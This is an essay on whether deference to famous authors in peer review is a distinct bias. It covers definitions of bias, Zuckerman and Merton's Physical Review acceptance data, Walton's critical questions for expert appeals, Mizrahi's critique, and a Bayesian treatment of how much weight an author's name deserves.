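# Is the argument from authority a distinct bias in peer review?

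## Peer review, author status and the question

In peer review, researchers judge other researchers' work before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a funder pays for it. In many fields these reviewers, or referees, can see who the author is. To argue from authority is to conclude that a claim is true or probable because an expert holds it. A reviewer who thinks better of a paper because a Nobel laureate wrote it seems to be doing this. Sociologists, economists and philosophers have studied this behaviour for more than fifty years, under several names and with different ideas of what would make it a fault.

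### From submission to decision

An author sends a manuscript to a journal, where an editor reads it first. The editor may reject it immediately or, at some journals, accept it immediately. Otherwise, the editor sends it to a few specialists, who write reports and recommend an outcome, usually on a scale from acceptance through revision to rejection. The editor then decides. An author's name can therefore affect both the editor who sorts the incoming papers and the reviewers who read some of them.

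Many accounts date this arrangement to 1665, when the Royal Society of London authorised Henry Oldenburg's *Philosophical Transactions*. In *Peer review*, Baldwin (2024) traces that origin story to a 1971 sociology paper, Zuckerman and Merton's *Patterns of Evaluation in Science*. Zuckerman and Merton, however, found only "slight beginnings" of refereeing in the first journals.

*Commensuration Bias in Peer Review* (Lee, 2015) reports that editors at leading science journals ask reviewers about a paper's novelty, its significance and the soundness of its methods. *No Peeking* (Ballantyne and Celniker, 2024) separates "vigilance" tasks, which assess whether the methods and arguments are properly aimed at truth, from "interestingness" tasks, which assess what the paper would contribute to a field and how much notice other researchers would take of it. A famous author's paper may well attract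 more readers, so the name could help a reviewer predict how much notice it will get, but not whether the statistics are right.

Grant review differs again, because the applicant is part of what reviewers assess. Lee reports that in 2014 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked reviewers for separate scores for a proposal's significance, innovation and approach, and for the investigator's qualifications and the institution's resources. An NIH panel member who considered the applicant's record was therefore following instructions, whereas a journal referee could not justify doing so on those grounds.

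Forms of peer review differ in who knows the authors' identities. Under single-blind review, reviewers know who the authors are but stay anonymous themselves. Ballantyne and Celniker give the example of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which until recently also let members of the Academy choose the reviewers for their own submissions. Double-blind review hides authors and reviewers from each other, but the editor still knows who the authors are. Triple-blind review hides the authors from the editors too. The philosophy journal *Ergo* uses triple-blind review, and its editors ask any invited reviewer who recognises the author to decline without giving the reason, since the reason would give the editor information about the author.

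A status cue is information about an author's standing that a reviewer can see, such as the author's name, institution, seniority or prizes. A status effect is the change that such a cue causes in an evaluation. This effect may or may not be justified, and calling it a bias assumes that it is not.

### Two definitions of bias

The broader of the two definitions comes from the philosopher Thomas Kelly's *Bias* (2022). In the wording that Ballantyne and Celniker borrow from Kelly, bias is "a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness". A *genuine* norm is one that really binds people, which Kelly contrasts with merely conventional or statistical norms, according to Kishore's 2024 review of the book. *Systematic* rules out random error, which is common among reviewers. Zuckerman and Merton cite two biomedical journals whose referees agreed on whether a paper was acceptable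 75 per cent of the time, when chance alone would have produced 62 per cent agreement. Disagreement of this kind makes review unreliable but doesn't favour anyone in particular.

Research on peer review mostly works with a narrower idea. In *Bias in peer review*, Lee, Sugimoto and colleagues (2013) argue that the literature on bias rests on an implicit ideal of impartiality, which raises questions of its own once made explicit. They also doubt, on empirical grounds, whether many of the alleged biases exist or are as extensive as critics suppose. In Lee's later restatement, a reviewer is biased if they deviate from the impartial application of the review criteria. *Prestige over merit* (2025), a study of language models as reviewers, similarly defines impartial reviewers as those who apply the criteria consistently and uniformly to every submission.

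The definitions often agree. Kelly's leaves the norm open, and impartiality is an obvious candidate; a sports referee who favours one team is biased by anyone's definition. But other norms are possible, such as fitting one's beliefs to the evidence, and Ballantyne and Celniker describe a case in which that norm conflicts with impartiality. Suppose a reviewer knows that 95 per cent of an author's past papers were good, and that their own judgement of papers is less reliable than that. Trusting the record will then lead to better decisions than trusting a blind reading of the manuscript, so fitting one's beliefs to the evidence requires using the record. Yet the reviewer might now turn down the same manuscript, read in the same way, if it came from an unknown author, which would clearly violate the standard of uniform criteria.

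Ballantyne and Celniker do not accept that the case entitles reviewers to look at names. They argue that reviewers can never know in practice when a track record is a proper basis for judging a new manuscript, and they therefore count it as irrelevant. That is a claim about how good the evidence is, and it could turn out false in some field. Impartiality requires treating like cases alike, but this leaves open whether two identical manuscripts by authors with very different records are like cases, which is what the parties dispute.

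The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. Lee points out that reviewers and editors tend to undervalue studies that find no statistically significant effect. In one survey of 4,600 papers, the share reporting positive results ranged from 70.2 per cent in space science to 91.5 per cent in psychology and psychiatry. A reviewer who applies this preference to every author treats them uniformly, but the practice still distorts the published record, and Lee counts it as a bias because it works against science's aims. Lee adds that a scientific community might do best with a suitable mixture of partial reviewers, in which case some violations of impartiality would serve accuracy.

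Criticizing Kelly's account, a reviewer of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* imagines a basketball referee who always calls one type of foul wrongly, against both teams equally. The errors are systematic, so the referee is biased on Kelly's account, though most people would say incompetent. The reviewer also denies that accuracy is a genuine norm, because people who fit their beliefs to misleading evidence end up wrong without being biased. This is a useful correction for author names, because if a peer reviewer had good grounds for trusting a famous author whose paper turned out to be bad, the bad outcome alone would not show bias.

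Kelly accepts that norms can conflict. In the abstract of his lecture *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, he holds that rationality sometimes requires a person to be biased, in the pejorative sense. The reviewer with the 95 per cent author may be in this position, holding a reasonable belief that makes them a biased referee. Anyone who calls a status effect a bias therefore has to name the norm it breaks.

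### One effect, several labels

Writers on peer review have at least five names for what happens when an author's standing improves a paper's chances. Suppose a Nobel laureate in chemistry submits a paper on vaccine policy. Authority bias would be giving too much weight to the laureate's presumed expertise. Prestige bias would be favouring the paper because the laureate is eminent, whatever they know about vaccines. Status bias is a looser term for any undue advantage that comes with rank, including seniority. Affiliation bias is undue influence from the author's associations, such as their university, employer or country, and it can work for or against the author. The halo effect, a term from general psychology, is the tendency of one good impression to spread, as when a reviewer who admires the laureate's chemistry also finds the paper's statistics convincing.

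The literature does not keep to these definitions. In *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*, Frachtenberg and McConville (2022) describe authority bias as attributing greater accuracy to the opinions of authority figures. They give "the halo effect", "status bias" and "prestige bias" as other names for it, and use "prestige bias" themselves. Their study covers 56 computer systems conferences, and its measures of prestige include authors' publication counts and citations. These measures track how well known an author is, but they don't show whether a reviewer trusts the author's expertise or is merely impressed.

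The *Affiliation bias* entry in the Catalogue of Bias, an online reference work on biases in health evidence, lists prestige bias and authority bias as overlapping but related concepts. It distinguishes affiliation bias more sharply from allegiance bias (commitment to a theory or treatment) and sponsorship bias (distortion in a sponsor's favour). Even so, it counts "reputational" associations as affiliations, and one of its two examples is an experiment in which famous authors, as well as leading companies, fared better when reviewers saw their names. The glossary of FORRT, a network for training in open research, illustrates *Affiliation bias* with editors who prefer work from prestigious institutions. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) classes that preference as prestige bias and treats nationality as a separate bias. *Bias in Peer Review of Forensic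 Psychiatry Publications* (2025) defines bias as "systematic deviation from the truth" and lists the halo effect separately among more than a dozen kinds.

So a finding reported as "prestige bias" in one paper may be the same as one reported as "affiliation bias" in another, and neither label shows that anybody tested how reviewers reached their judgments. The labels also tend to imply that the influence is unjustified. The Catalogue's definition of affiliation bias, for instance, covers only influence that goes beyond real differences in research quality, so a study that finds an effect of affiliation has not yet found affiliation bias in that sense.

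### From the Matthew effect to the referees' files

The empirical question grew out of the sociology of science. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates to describe how eminent scientists get a disproportionate share of the credit when they collaborate with obscure ones or independently make the same discovery. The effect is named after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more. Merton later conceded that he had relied so heavily on Zuckerman's material that the paper should have appeared under both their names.

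The Matthew effect in this original form concerns credit for discoveries already made. *Sociology of refereeing* (Zuckerman and Merton, 1971) examines the separate question of whether standing also helps a paper get published. Zuckerman and Merton obtained the archives of *The Physical Review*, then the leading journal in physics, for 1948 to 1956. They sorted its authors into three ranks. The highest held 91 physicists who had won at least one of the ten most respected awards in the field. The second held 583 whom the American Institute of Physics considered important enough for its historical survey. The third held the remaining 8,864, from whom they drew a sample. They concentrated on single-author papers because the journal accepted about 95 per cent of the others, which left little variation to explain.

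The journal accepted 90 per cent of the papers from the highest rank, 86 per cent from the second and 73 per cent from the third. It accepted 91 per cent of the papers from physicists at the seventeen leading universities and 72 per cent from those elsewhere. Zuckerman and Merton saw two possible explanations, which could both be partly true. Editors and referees might give eminent authors the benefit of the doubt, or eminent authors might submit better papers because they have more talent, more resources and sharper colleagues to read their drafts.

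They favoured quality as the explanation, for two main reasons. If eminence swayed decisions, older eminent physicists should have done best, but acceptance in the highest rank fell from 96 per cent for authors in their thirties to 80 per cent for those over fifty. The relative rank of author and referee also did not seem to matter, since junior referees were no more deferential to eminent authors than senior referees were. The editors of *Physics Today*, which published the study, told physicists in an editorial headed *Something we can feel proud of* that they had every right to feel proud.

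The evidence is weaker than that. Rank still made a difference within each age group. Among authors in their thirties, the acceptance rates for the three ranks were 96, 89 and 77 per cent. This pattern is equally consistent with better physicists writing better papers and with editors being lenient towards prizewinners of any age. The comparison of referees has a more serious problem, which is that most of the highest-ranked authors' papers never reached an outside referee. The journal's two editors decided 87 per cent of that rank's papers by themselves, against 58 per cent of the third rank's. The table matching referees to authors contains only 36 judgements of the highest rank's papers, about seven of them by third-rank referees. A test on so few judgements could easily miss deference by referees. It also can't detect deference by the editors, who could see the names and accepted 78 per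 cent of the highest rank's papers immediately.

Zuckerman and Merton described a "draconian experiment" that would settle the matter. Matched groups of referees would judge the same manuscripts under different authors' names, without knowing that the names differed between groups. Zuckerman and Merton thought the experiment could not be run, for both ethical and practical reasons, but later researchers have run versions of it.

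Their results bear on three questions. Does an author's status change how reviewers evaluate the same paper? If so, is that an error or a reasonable inference from what they know about the author? If it is an error, is undue trust in expertise a separate kind of error, with its own causes and remedies, or is it prestige bias under a name from logic?

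## The logical form of an appeal to authority

Logic textbooks traditionally listed the appeal to authority among the fallacies, so describing a reviewer as arguing from authority can sound like an accusation. In its shortest form the argument has a single premise:

1. Expert E says that p.
2. Therefore, p.

Here p can be any claim, such as "this drug lowers blood pressure". The argument is deductively invalid because the premise can be true while the conclusion is false. An expert who is mistaken or lying may say that the drug works when it doesn't. Seidel (2014), in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, contrasts this argument with a valid version, which adds the premise that everything E says is true. No real expert satisfies that premise.

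Many good arguments are invalid in this sense. *On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014) gives an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an object looks red to someone, who concludes that it is red. The conclusion is reasonable until the observer learns that a red light is shining on the object. The object may still be red, since red things also look red in red light, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so. Pollock called information of this kind an undercutter, and a reason for thinking the conclusion false a rebutter. A good defeasible argument supports its conclusion until an undercutter or a rebutter turns up. In the case of the drug, news that the manufacturer pays the expert would be an undercutter, and a large trial in which blood pressure stayed the same would be a rebutter.

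### Walton's scheme and its six questions

Douglas Walton, a philosopher who specialised in informal fallacies, treated the appeal to an expert as a defeasible argument with a standard form, or scheme. The version he published with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno in 2008 has two premises:

- Major premise: E is an expert in a subject that includes the claim A.
- Minor premise: E asserts that A is true.
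- Conclusion: A is true.

A longer version adds the link between them: if an expert in a subject asserts a claim within it, the claim is true. Walton means this as a rule with exceptions. People may presume that an expert is right as long as they have no evidence to the contrary. Six critical questions go with the scheme:

1. Expertise: how credible is E as an expert?
2. Field: is E an expert in the field to which A belongs?
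3. Opinion: what did E say that implies A?
4. Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable?
5. Consistency: does A agree with what other experts say?
6. Backup evidence: does E have evidence for A?

Once someone asks one of these questions, the person relying on the expert must answer it adequately before treating A as established, and each good answer strengthens the argument. But if asking were always enough to require an answer, a sceptic could block any appeal to an expert indefinitely. Carneades, a computer model of argument that Walton helped develop, therefore assigns the burden of proof question by question. The person citing the expert must answer some questions, while for others the critic must give grounds for the doubt.

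*The Devil is in the Framework* (Makuła, 2022) shows that the strength of an appeal to authority can depend on facts the appeal leaves out. In its example, someone says that COVID-19 vaccines are unsafe because a medical doctor says so. The doctor might be a paediatrician who has no evidence, whom the speaker has misquoted and whom the specialists contradict, or a vaccinologist who has good evidence and the agreement of other vaccinologists. The speaker's sentence is the same in both cases, so nobody can judge the argument from the sentence alone.

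According to Walton, the fallacy is treating an expert's word as beyond question. He thinks people are prone to this because of a halo effect around authorities, and because a layperson who challenges an expert can easily look presumptuous.

### Locke and the fear of looking immodest

John Locke was mainly concerned with the fear of looking presumptuous when he described the *argumentum ad verecundiam* in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). Textbooks now use the phrase as a Latin name for the appeal to authority, but *verecundia* means modesty or a sense of shame. Locke had in mind a speaker who cites men with a great reputation for learning, eminence or power, so that anyone who disagrees will seem proud or insolent. He objected that a listener's silence out of respect "argues not another man's opinion to be right", meaning that it is not evidence that the opinion is true.

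Goodwin (1997), in *Forms of Authority and the Real Argumentum ad Verecundiam*, argues that Locke was describing deference to people of great dignity, not reliance on experts. Goodwin classifies authorities by what people say about someone who fails to follow them. A soldier who ignores an order is called disobedient, a patient who ignores a doctor's advice is called imprudent, and someone who contradicts a person of great dignity is called shameless. Goodwin's example of this last kind of authority is the ancient Roman Senate, which could neither pass laws nor carry them out, yet dominated politics through advice alone. When Mark Antony defied the Senate, Cicero called him arrogant and shameless.

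Goodwin gives the modern example of a client who listens to a lawyer, appears to agree, and then does something else. The client had objections but was too embarrassed to voice them. The lawyer was offering expertise, but the client treated the advice as a matter of dignity.

Trusting experts because they are usually right is different from deferring to them out of politeness. A patient who takes the pills because the doctor is usually right has a reason to expect them to work, though it may be a poor one, while a patient who says nothing because arguing would be rude has no such reason. Checking the doctor's record would help the first patient, but the second needs permission to disagree. *Arguments from authority and expert opinion in computational argumentation systems* likewise treats the distinction between expert opinion and another kind of authority as essential to curing uncritical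 acceptance. Goodwin does not claim that every appeal to dignity is fallacious, or that such appeals are the only way reliance on experts can go wrong.

Locke's account fits journal reviewing imperfectly. An author cannot accuse an anonymous referee of insolence, but a junior referee may still hesitate to tell an editor that a famous physicist has made an elementary mistake. Goodwin allows that people may accuse themselves of insolence, so a referee may feel presumptuous even without an audience. Members of a grant panel may defer to a senior colleague in the room, but they are then deferring to a fellow reviewer, not to the applicant.

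### Mizrahi's case against expert opinion

Even without social pressure, an appeal to an expert is only as good as the expert's judgement. In *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, Mizrahi (2013) argues that expert judgement is much worse than people suppose. On his view, such an argument is weak unless an expert's saying p makes p significantly more likely to be true, and research on expertise suggests that it does not. By "weak" he means that the argument gives little or no support in the first place, not just that it is defeasible.

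Much of Mizrahi's evidence comes from studies of prediction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied forecasts by academics, economists, policymakers and journalists over a long period, and found them only slightly more accurate than chance. Another study found that senior physicians were no better than interns at predicting what end-of-life care their elderly patients would want, although they had spent much more time with those patients. Robyn Dawes found that clinical psychologists got no better results from therapy than non-experts did. Mizrahi also cites an estimate, from a book by David Freedman, that researchers reject about two-thirds of the findings in top medical journals after a few years. He compares trusting experts to trusting a watch that is right 55 per cent of the time.

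Some of his figures support the opposite conclusion. Freedman also reports a 1 in 12 chance that a physician's diagnosis is wrong enough to risk significant harm, so eleven in twelve diagnoses are either right or less dangerously wrong. At Cook County Hospital in Chicago, emergency staff diagnosed heart attacks with 75 per cent accuracy when they relied on their own judgement and 95 per cent when they followed a set procedure. This is a good argument for the procedure, but even without it the staff were much more accurate than Mizrahi's watch.

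His best-known example is cold fusion. In 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, but other scientists failed to replicate the result. Anyone who took their word for it ended up with a false belief. Walton's field question would have helped, because the claim was about nuclear physics and their expertise was in electrochemistry. The consistency question would also have helped once the replications failed.

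In a later paper, *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* (2018), Mizrahi asks whether experts deserve trust because they escape the biases of novices. He found 17 relevant studies in a literature search. None found experts immune, though some found them less biased than novices. Experienced clinicians showed less confirmation bias than students, and a contextual bias affected expert fingerprint examiners less than novices. Mizrahi concludes that people should not trust expert judgements, since they are biased in much the same way as novices' judgements. This does not follow, because a physician may be as overconfident as a medical student and still recognise far more diseases.

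One could reply to Mizrahi that people who do no better than chance are not really experts. Seidel is cautious about this reply because no evidence could then count against the reliability of experts. He puts more weight on the kinds of claim that the studies tested. Forecasts are among the riskiest claims experts make, and a historian who cannot predict wars may still be right about when past wars took place. The evidence also comes mainly from politics, medicine, psychology and economics, where predictions may be unusually difficult. Hinton (2015), in *Mizrahi and Seidel*, accepts that expert predictions are unreliable but agrees with Seidel that this is no reason to distrust expert opinion in general.

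Seidel adds that general scepticism about experts undermines itself, since Mizrahi learned about the failings of experts from experts. Mizrahi replies that he relies on experimental procedures and not on anybody's opinion. He distinguishes epistemic trust (believing p because a scientist judges that p) from professional trust (trusting a scientist to follow the proper protocols). But a reader who was not in the laboratory usually has only the experimenters' word that they followed the protocol. Professional trust therefore seems to include some of the reliance on testimony that Mizrahi wanted to avoid.

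Walton objects that Mizrahi has reduced the scheme to one premise and ignored what the critical questions can add. Mizrahi had anticipated this with a dilemma about whether the expert has evidence for p. If the expert has evidence, people who accept p do so partly because of that evidence, and may be able to "cut the middleman" and consult it directly. If the expert has none, they should not accept p. Either way, they do not accept p just because the expert says so. Mizrahi constructs a parallel dilemma about whether other experts agree.

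Makuła concludes that the dispute is verbal, because Mizrahi excludes every case with supporting evidence or agreement among experts and so limits his thesis to arguments that Walton would also call weak. This conclusion goes a little too far, because an argument may mention no evidence even though the expert has plenty. For example, a patient may have only the doctor's word while the doctor has the test results. Whether that patient should believe the doctor is a real question that changing definitions will not answer.

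The dilemma is more troublesome for a peer reviewer than for a patient, because the reviewer has the manuscript and the training to assess it, and the journal has asked for an assessment of the evidence itself. If the reviewer can check something in the manuscript, going by the author's reputation means relying on indirect evidence when direct evidence is available. But the reviewer can't check some things from a manuscript, such as whether the technicians handled the samples as described, and has to trust somebody about those.

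### What a reviewer infers from a name

The reviewer's inference resembles Walton's scheme without quite matching it. Written out, it would be something like this:

1. A distinguished researcher wrote this paper.
2. Distinguished researchers usually write good papers.
3. Therefore, this paper is probably good.

How strongly these premises support the conclusion depends partly on how often such authors' papers are good and on what the reviewer has already learned from reading this paper. The form differs from the textbook argument in several ways.

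Referees usually don't state an appeal to authority. Their reports discuss methods and results, and a referee who has been influenced by a name may honestly believe that only the methods and results mattered. In a debate, an opponent can ask the speaker Walton's questions, but an editor cannot question an argument that isn't in the report. The influence may not even be an argument. A reviewer who admires the author may read an ambiguous sentence more charitably or stop looking for mistakes sooner, in which case the premises listed above would describe reasoning that never took place.

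The conclusion also differs from the textbook case, in which an expert says that a drug works and the listener concludes that it does. In peer review, the author says that the drug works and the reviewer concludes that *the paper is good*, which is a claim about its methods, originality and importance that the author may never have made. If the author did make that claim, their word would be poor evidence for it. A paper can also be good even if its main claim turns out to be false, provided the work was careful and the result was worth reporting.

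Finally, the reviewer often knows only where the author works. "This paper comes from a famous university, so it is probably good" needs a further premise linking the university to the author's ability in the relevant field. A mathematics department may deserve its reputation while one of its members writes poor papers in economics. Prizes and appointments show that other people have taken the author for an expert, which Seidel distinguishes from being one. They are evidence of expertise only to the extent that prize committees and universities choose well.

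### Six questions for one review

Suppose that a famous laboratory, known for its work on how proteins misfold in the brain, submits a paper on a blood test for Parkinson's disease. The test has correctly classified 22 of 24 people. A reviewer writes: "The sample is small and the authors do not explain how they chose the cut-off, but this group's work is always careful. I recommend acceptance." This reviewer is unusually candid, which makes the argument easy to examine. The reviewer accepts on the group's authority that it chose the cut-off properly. If the group instead tried many values and kept whichever best separated the patients from the healthy people, the test will probably do worse on anyone new.

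The expertise question is harder to answer than it looks, because the head of the laboratory has the reputation but a new doctoral student may have done the analysis. The review is weak on the field question, because the laboratory is famous for protein chemistry and choosing a cut-off is a problem in diagnostic statistics. It is weaker still on the opinion question, because the authors have not said how they chose the cut-off, so the reviewer is relying on their authority for something they never asserted.

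"Always careful" at least partly answers the trustworthiness question. But Walton also asks whether an expert is biased, and the authors have an obvious interest in publishing an accurate test. The consistency question may have no answer, since nobody else may have tried the test. A reviewer who insisted on agreement from other experts would reject anything new, so a lack of comment from them should not count for much either way.

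The reviewer could settle the remaining question, that of backup evidence, by asking the authors in a sentence or two of the report how they chose the cut-off and whether the test works on a second group of people. The authors' fame would add very little to a satisfactory answer on this point, and it should not save the paper if the answer is unsatisfactory.

The same laboratory's reputation might justify a different conclusion in the same review. Suppose the paper states that technicians froze every blood sample within an hour. The reviewer cannot verify this, but the authors clearly assert it, it falls within their expertise, and a record of careful laboratory work is relevant to it. The reviewer could reasonably argue from authority and provisionally believe them.

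### Fallacy and bias

According to Hansen (2024), academic writers on fallacies mostly treat them as deceptively bad arguments, although in popular usage a fallacy is often just a widely held false belief. In the academic sense, one can find a fallacy by examining a single piece of reasoning, and the review of the blood test contains such a fallacy. Bias in Kelly's sense is systematic, so one bad judgement is not enough to establish it.

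A reviewer can commit the fallacy without having the bias. Suppose a reviewer has written a hundred reports whose recommendations, taken together, favour neither famous nor unknown authors. In one report, the reviewer accepts a proof without reading it, reasoning that a Fields medallist could not have made a mistake. The argument is bad even if the proof is correct, but it is an isolated lapse.

A reviewer can favor famous authors without ever appealing to reputation, for example by spending three hours on each paper by an unknown author and one hour on each paper by a famous one. Every error in the reports may be real, and every recommendation to reject may follow from the errors listed. But if the two groups of papers are equally good, the reviewer will find more errors in the unknown authors' papers and recommend rejecting more of them. An editor could read any one of these reports without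 finding a bad argument, and would have to compare many of them to notice the difference.

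## When an author's name is evidence about a paper

If distinguished researchers write sound papers more often than unknown researchers do, a famous name is evidence that a paper is sound, and a reviewer who counts it in the paper's favour is not necessarily making a mistake. How much the name adds depends on what the reviewer can learn from the paper itself.

### Argument and authority

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a blog post about reasoning with probabilities, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a listener, Arthur, who hears two surprising claims about rocks, one from a famous geologist and the other from a teenage delinquent. Neither gives reasons, so Arthur sensibly judges the geologist's claim 90 per cent probable and the teenager's 10 per cent. Arthur then hears two surprising claims about physics from strangers. One stranger gives a detailed argument with references, and the other gives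 a weak argument that relies on leaps of faith. Arthur again judges the first claim 90 per cent probable and the second 10 per cent.

Authority and argument seem to carry equal weight only until Arthur learns more. If the geologist and the teenager present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, Arthur has little reason left to prefer the geologist. But the stranger with the better argument is still far more believable even after Arthur learns that both strangers have equal credentials.

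Yudkowsky explains the difference with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10 per cent of the night. While it is on, there is a 90 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put the chance at 9 per cent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 per cent, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler. In probability terms, the sprinkler *screens off* the night from the slipperiness.

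Arguments screen off experts in a similar way. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts tend to believe a claim because they have seen those arguments. An expert's belief is thus a sign that good arguments exist, and a listener who has the arguments no longer needs the sign. Yudkowsky writes this as

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument),

where the bar means "given". The equivalent for peer review is

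P(quality | paper, name) = P(quality | paper).

If this equation holds, a reviewer who has read the paper should reach the same judgement with or without the author's name.

Yudkowsky does not think such equations ever hold perfectly. The listener has to be able to follow the argument. A good authority is also more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a step may take intuitions that require thirty years' experience. Yudkowsky would give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. But he says a strong argument easily outweighs this advantage, and that he has found a small algebraic error in one of Jaynes's books.

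Commenters on the post raised further objections. One said that the arguments experts give in public are often only a small part of what convinced them. Another described a high-school student who checks every line of a proof and finds nothing wrong, and a mathematician who then glances at it and calls it invalid. Most people would believe the mathematician, although both have seen the whole argument. Others pointed out that people are bad at knowing whether they understand a technical argument well enough to judge it.

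One commenter called Yudkowsky's reasoning circular because it assumes that evidence causes experts' beliefs. One could assume the reverse, the commenter said, and show just as easily that authority screens off argument. Another commenter replied that experts often change their minds because of evidence, but their beliefs never change the evidence. That answers the objection for the evidence itself, but a reviewer's *impression* of the evidence may well change when the reviewer sees who wrote the paper.

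### What a reading leaves open

The equation for peer review holds only if everything linking the author's name to the paper's quality is on the page and the reviewer can assess it. Much of what makes an experiment sound is not on the page, such as whether the technicians in the blood-test example froze the samples within an hour. Levy (2023), in *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review*, notes that even scientific co-authors often cannot check one another's contributions, as when a physicist and a medical researcher work together. The author's name may be evidence about such matters that a reviewer could not get from the paper, however carefully they read it.

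In other cases, the information is in the paper but the reviewer cannot use it. An editor may choose a reviewer for their knowledge of a disease, but the paper may also depend on a statistical model the reviewer has never used. For that part of the paper, the reviewer is in the same position as the high-school student. Similarly, a reviewer who only has time to check ten of a proof's fifty lemmas learns something about the other forty from whether those ten are correct, but the author's record may still add to that.

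Reading a paper can even make the name *more* informative. Yudkowsky gives the example of two dice. Knowing that one die shows a six doesn't help predict the other, unless you also know that the total is seven. Similarly, a striking result may be due to a real effect or to a careless author. Suppose half of the effects that researchers test for in some field are real, and careful and careless authors both report a strong result 90 per cent of the time when the effect is real. When it is not, careful authors report a strong result 5 per cent of the time and careless authors 45 per cent. Before anyone sees the result, the effect has a 50 per cent chance of being real, whoever is testing for it. Once the author reports a strong result, the chance is 95 per cent if the author is careful and 67 per cent if not. A reviewer who could judge the author's care from the manuscript would not need the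 name, but manuscripts are often poor guides to that.

### How much weight a name should get

A reviewer can use Bayes' theorem to combine what an author's name suggests about a paper with what the reviewer finds on reading it. The theorem is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that the paper is sound divided by the probability that it is not. If 60 per cent of famous authors' papers in a field are sound and 30 per cent of unknown authors' papers are, the prior odds, before the reviewer reads anything, are 0.6/0.4 for a famous author and 0.3/0.7 for an unknown one.

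The reviewer then reads the paper and forms a favourable impression. The strength of this evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of forming such an impression if the paper is sound divided by the probability if it is unsound. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, which convert back into a probability.

| Probability that the paper is sound | Famous author | Unknown author |
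|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| After a favourable reading with ratio 2 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| After a favourable reading with ratio 20 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

A quick or inexpert reading, represented by a ratio of 2, narrows the gap between the papers only from 30 percentage points to 29. A careful reading, with a ratio of 20, narrows it to 7. A journal that required at least a 0.7 probability of soundness would accept only the famous author's paper after the quick reading, but both papers after the careful one. Careful reading also protects the journal against bad papers by famous authors, because an equally strong unfavourable impression (a ratio of 1/20) would lower the probability to 0.07 for the famous author's paper and 0.02 for the unknown author's.

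In this example, the name is still evidence after the reviewer has read the paper. The famous author's odds stay 3.5 times as high as the unknown author's, however good the reading is. But that difference rarely affects the decision when both probabilities are close to one or both are close to zero, so the name should matter less the better the reviewer reads.

This reasoning assumes that the reviewer's prior odds are right. A reviewer who believes that unknown authors write sound papers 10 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 30 per cent, will treat them unfairly even when applying Bayes' theorem correctly.

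### Counting the name twice

A reviewer with the right prior odds can still give the name too much weight by counting it twice. This can go unnoticed because the name may affect how the reviewer reads the paper.

Levy gives an extreme example of how someone's reading of a text can depend on respect for its author. The philosopher G. A. Cohen quoted a sentence about dialectic and class struggle by the French Marxist Étienne Balibar as an example of writing that nobody could clarify. Harry Frankfurt, who Levy suspects didn't have much background in Marxism, paraphrased it without much trouble. Levy thinks this is because Cohen had become disillusioned with Balibar's school and no longer read its work charitably.

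Reviewers seldom read as uncharitably as that, but Levy thinks smaller differences in charity often decide whether they recommend rejection or revision. He also thinks it is rational to read trusted authors more charitably, because reading time is scarce and, if a trusted author seems confused, the reader is more likely to be the one who is confused.

However, charitable reading makes approval weaker evidence, because a reader who works hard to find a good interpretation will approve more unsound papers as well as more sound ones. Suppose a charitable reader approves 90 per cent of sound papers and 75 per cent of unsound ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. A harsh reader approves only 50 per cent of sound papers and 10 per cent of unsound ones, a ratio of 5. If reviewers read famous authors charitably and unknown authors harshly, with the same prior odds as before, a famous author's approved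 paper has a 0.64 probability of being sound. An unknown author's has a 0.68 probability, because it has passed a harder test. A reviewer who does not notice reading them differently, and treats every approval as having a ratio of 2, will arrive at 0.75 and 0.46, and so rank the two papers in the wrong order.

The other kind of double counting happens when an editor combines reports. Suppose two reviewers each know the author's name, and each independently forms a favourable impression with a ratio of 2. Each correctly reports a probability of 0.75 for the famous author's paper, or 0.46 for the unknown author's. The editor treats the two reports as independent and multiplies their odds, which gives probabilities of 0.90 for the famous author and 0.42 for the unknown one. But each reviewer's odds already include the prior odds, so the editor has counted the author's reputation twice. Counting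 the reputation once and each reviewer's impression once gives 0.86 for the famous author and 0.63 for the unknown one.

This mistake makes a second favourable reading count against the unknown author. The paper stood at 0.46 after one favourable reading, and the editor lowered it to 0.42 after the second. No editor does this arithmetic, but an editor who treats two lukewarm recommendations as two separate reasons to reject is making much the same mistake. Editors can avoid it by asking reviewers what they found in the paper as well as for a verdict, or by hiding the author's name from reviewers and taking it into account once themselves.

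### Whether authorship is relevant to the task

Philosophers disagree about whether a name should influence a review at all. Levy believes that prestige is often higher-order evidence, which is evidence that good evidence exists. In an example he borrows from the anthropologist Dan Sperber, a reader who cannot follow the equations in a paper still has some reason to trust it more because they are there. An author who states an argument so precisely exposes it to refutation by people who can follow the equations. A post at a leading university may be similar evidence, because peers must have thought well of the author's work.

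Levy's main case is *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), a book by the philosopher Jason Stanley. The book grew out of a paper that three of the four most prestigious philosophy journals had rejected, yet by Stanley's account the book became the fifth most cited work since 2000 in those four journals. Critics take this as a sign that peer review fails to recognise quality. Levy replies that later readers have evidence that the reviewers lacked, including the book's publication by Oxford University Press, its many citations and Stanley's professorship at Yale. Levy says he has not read the book but is very confident that it is excellent.

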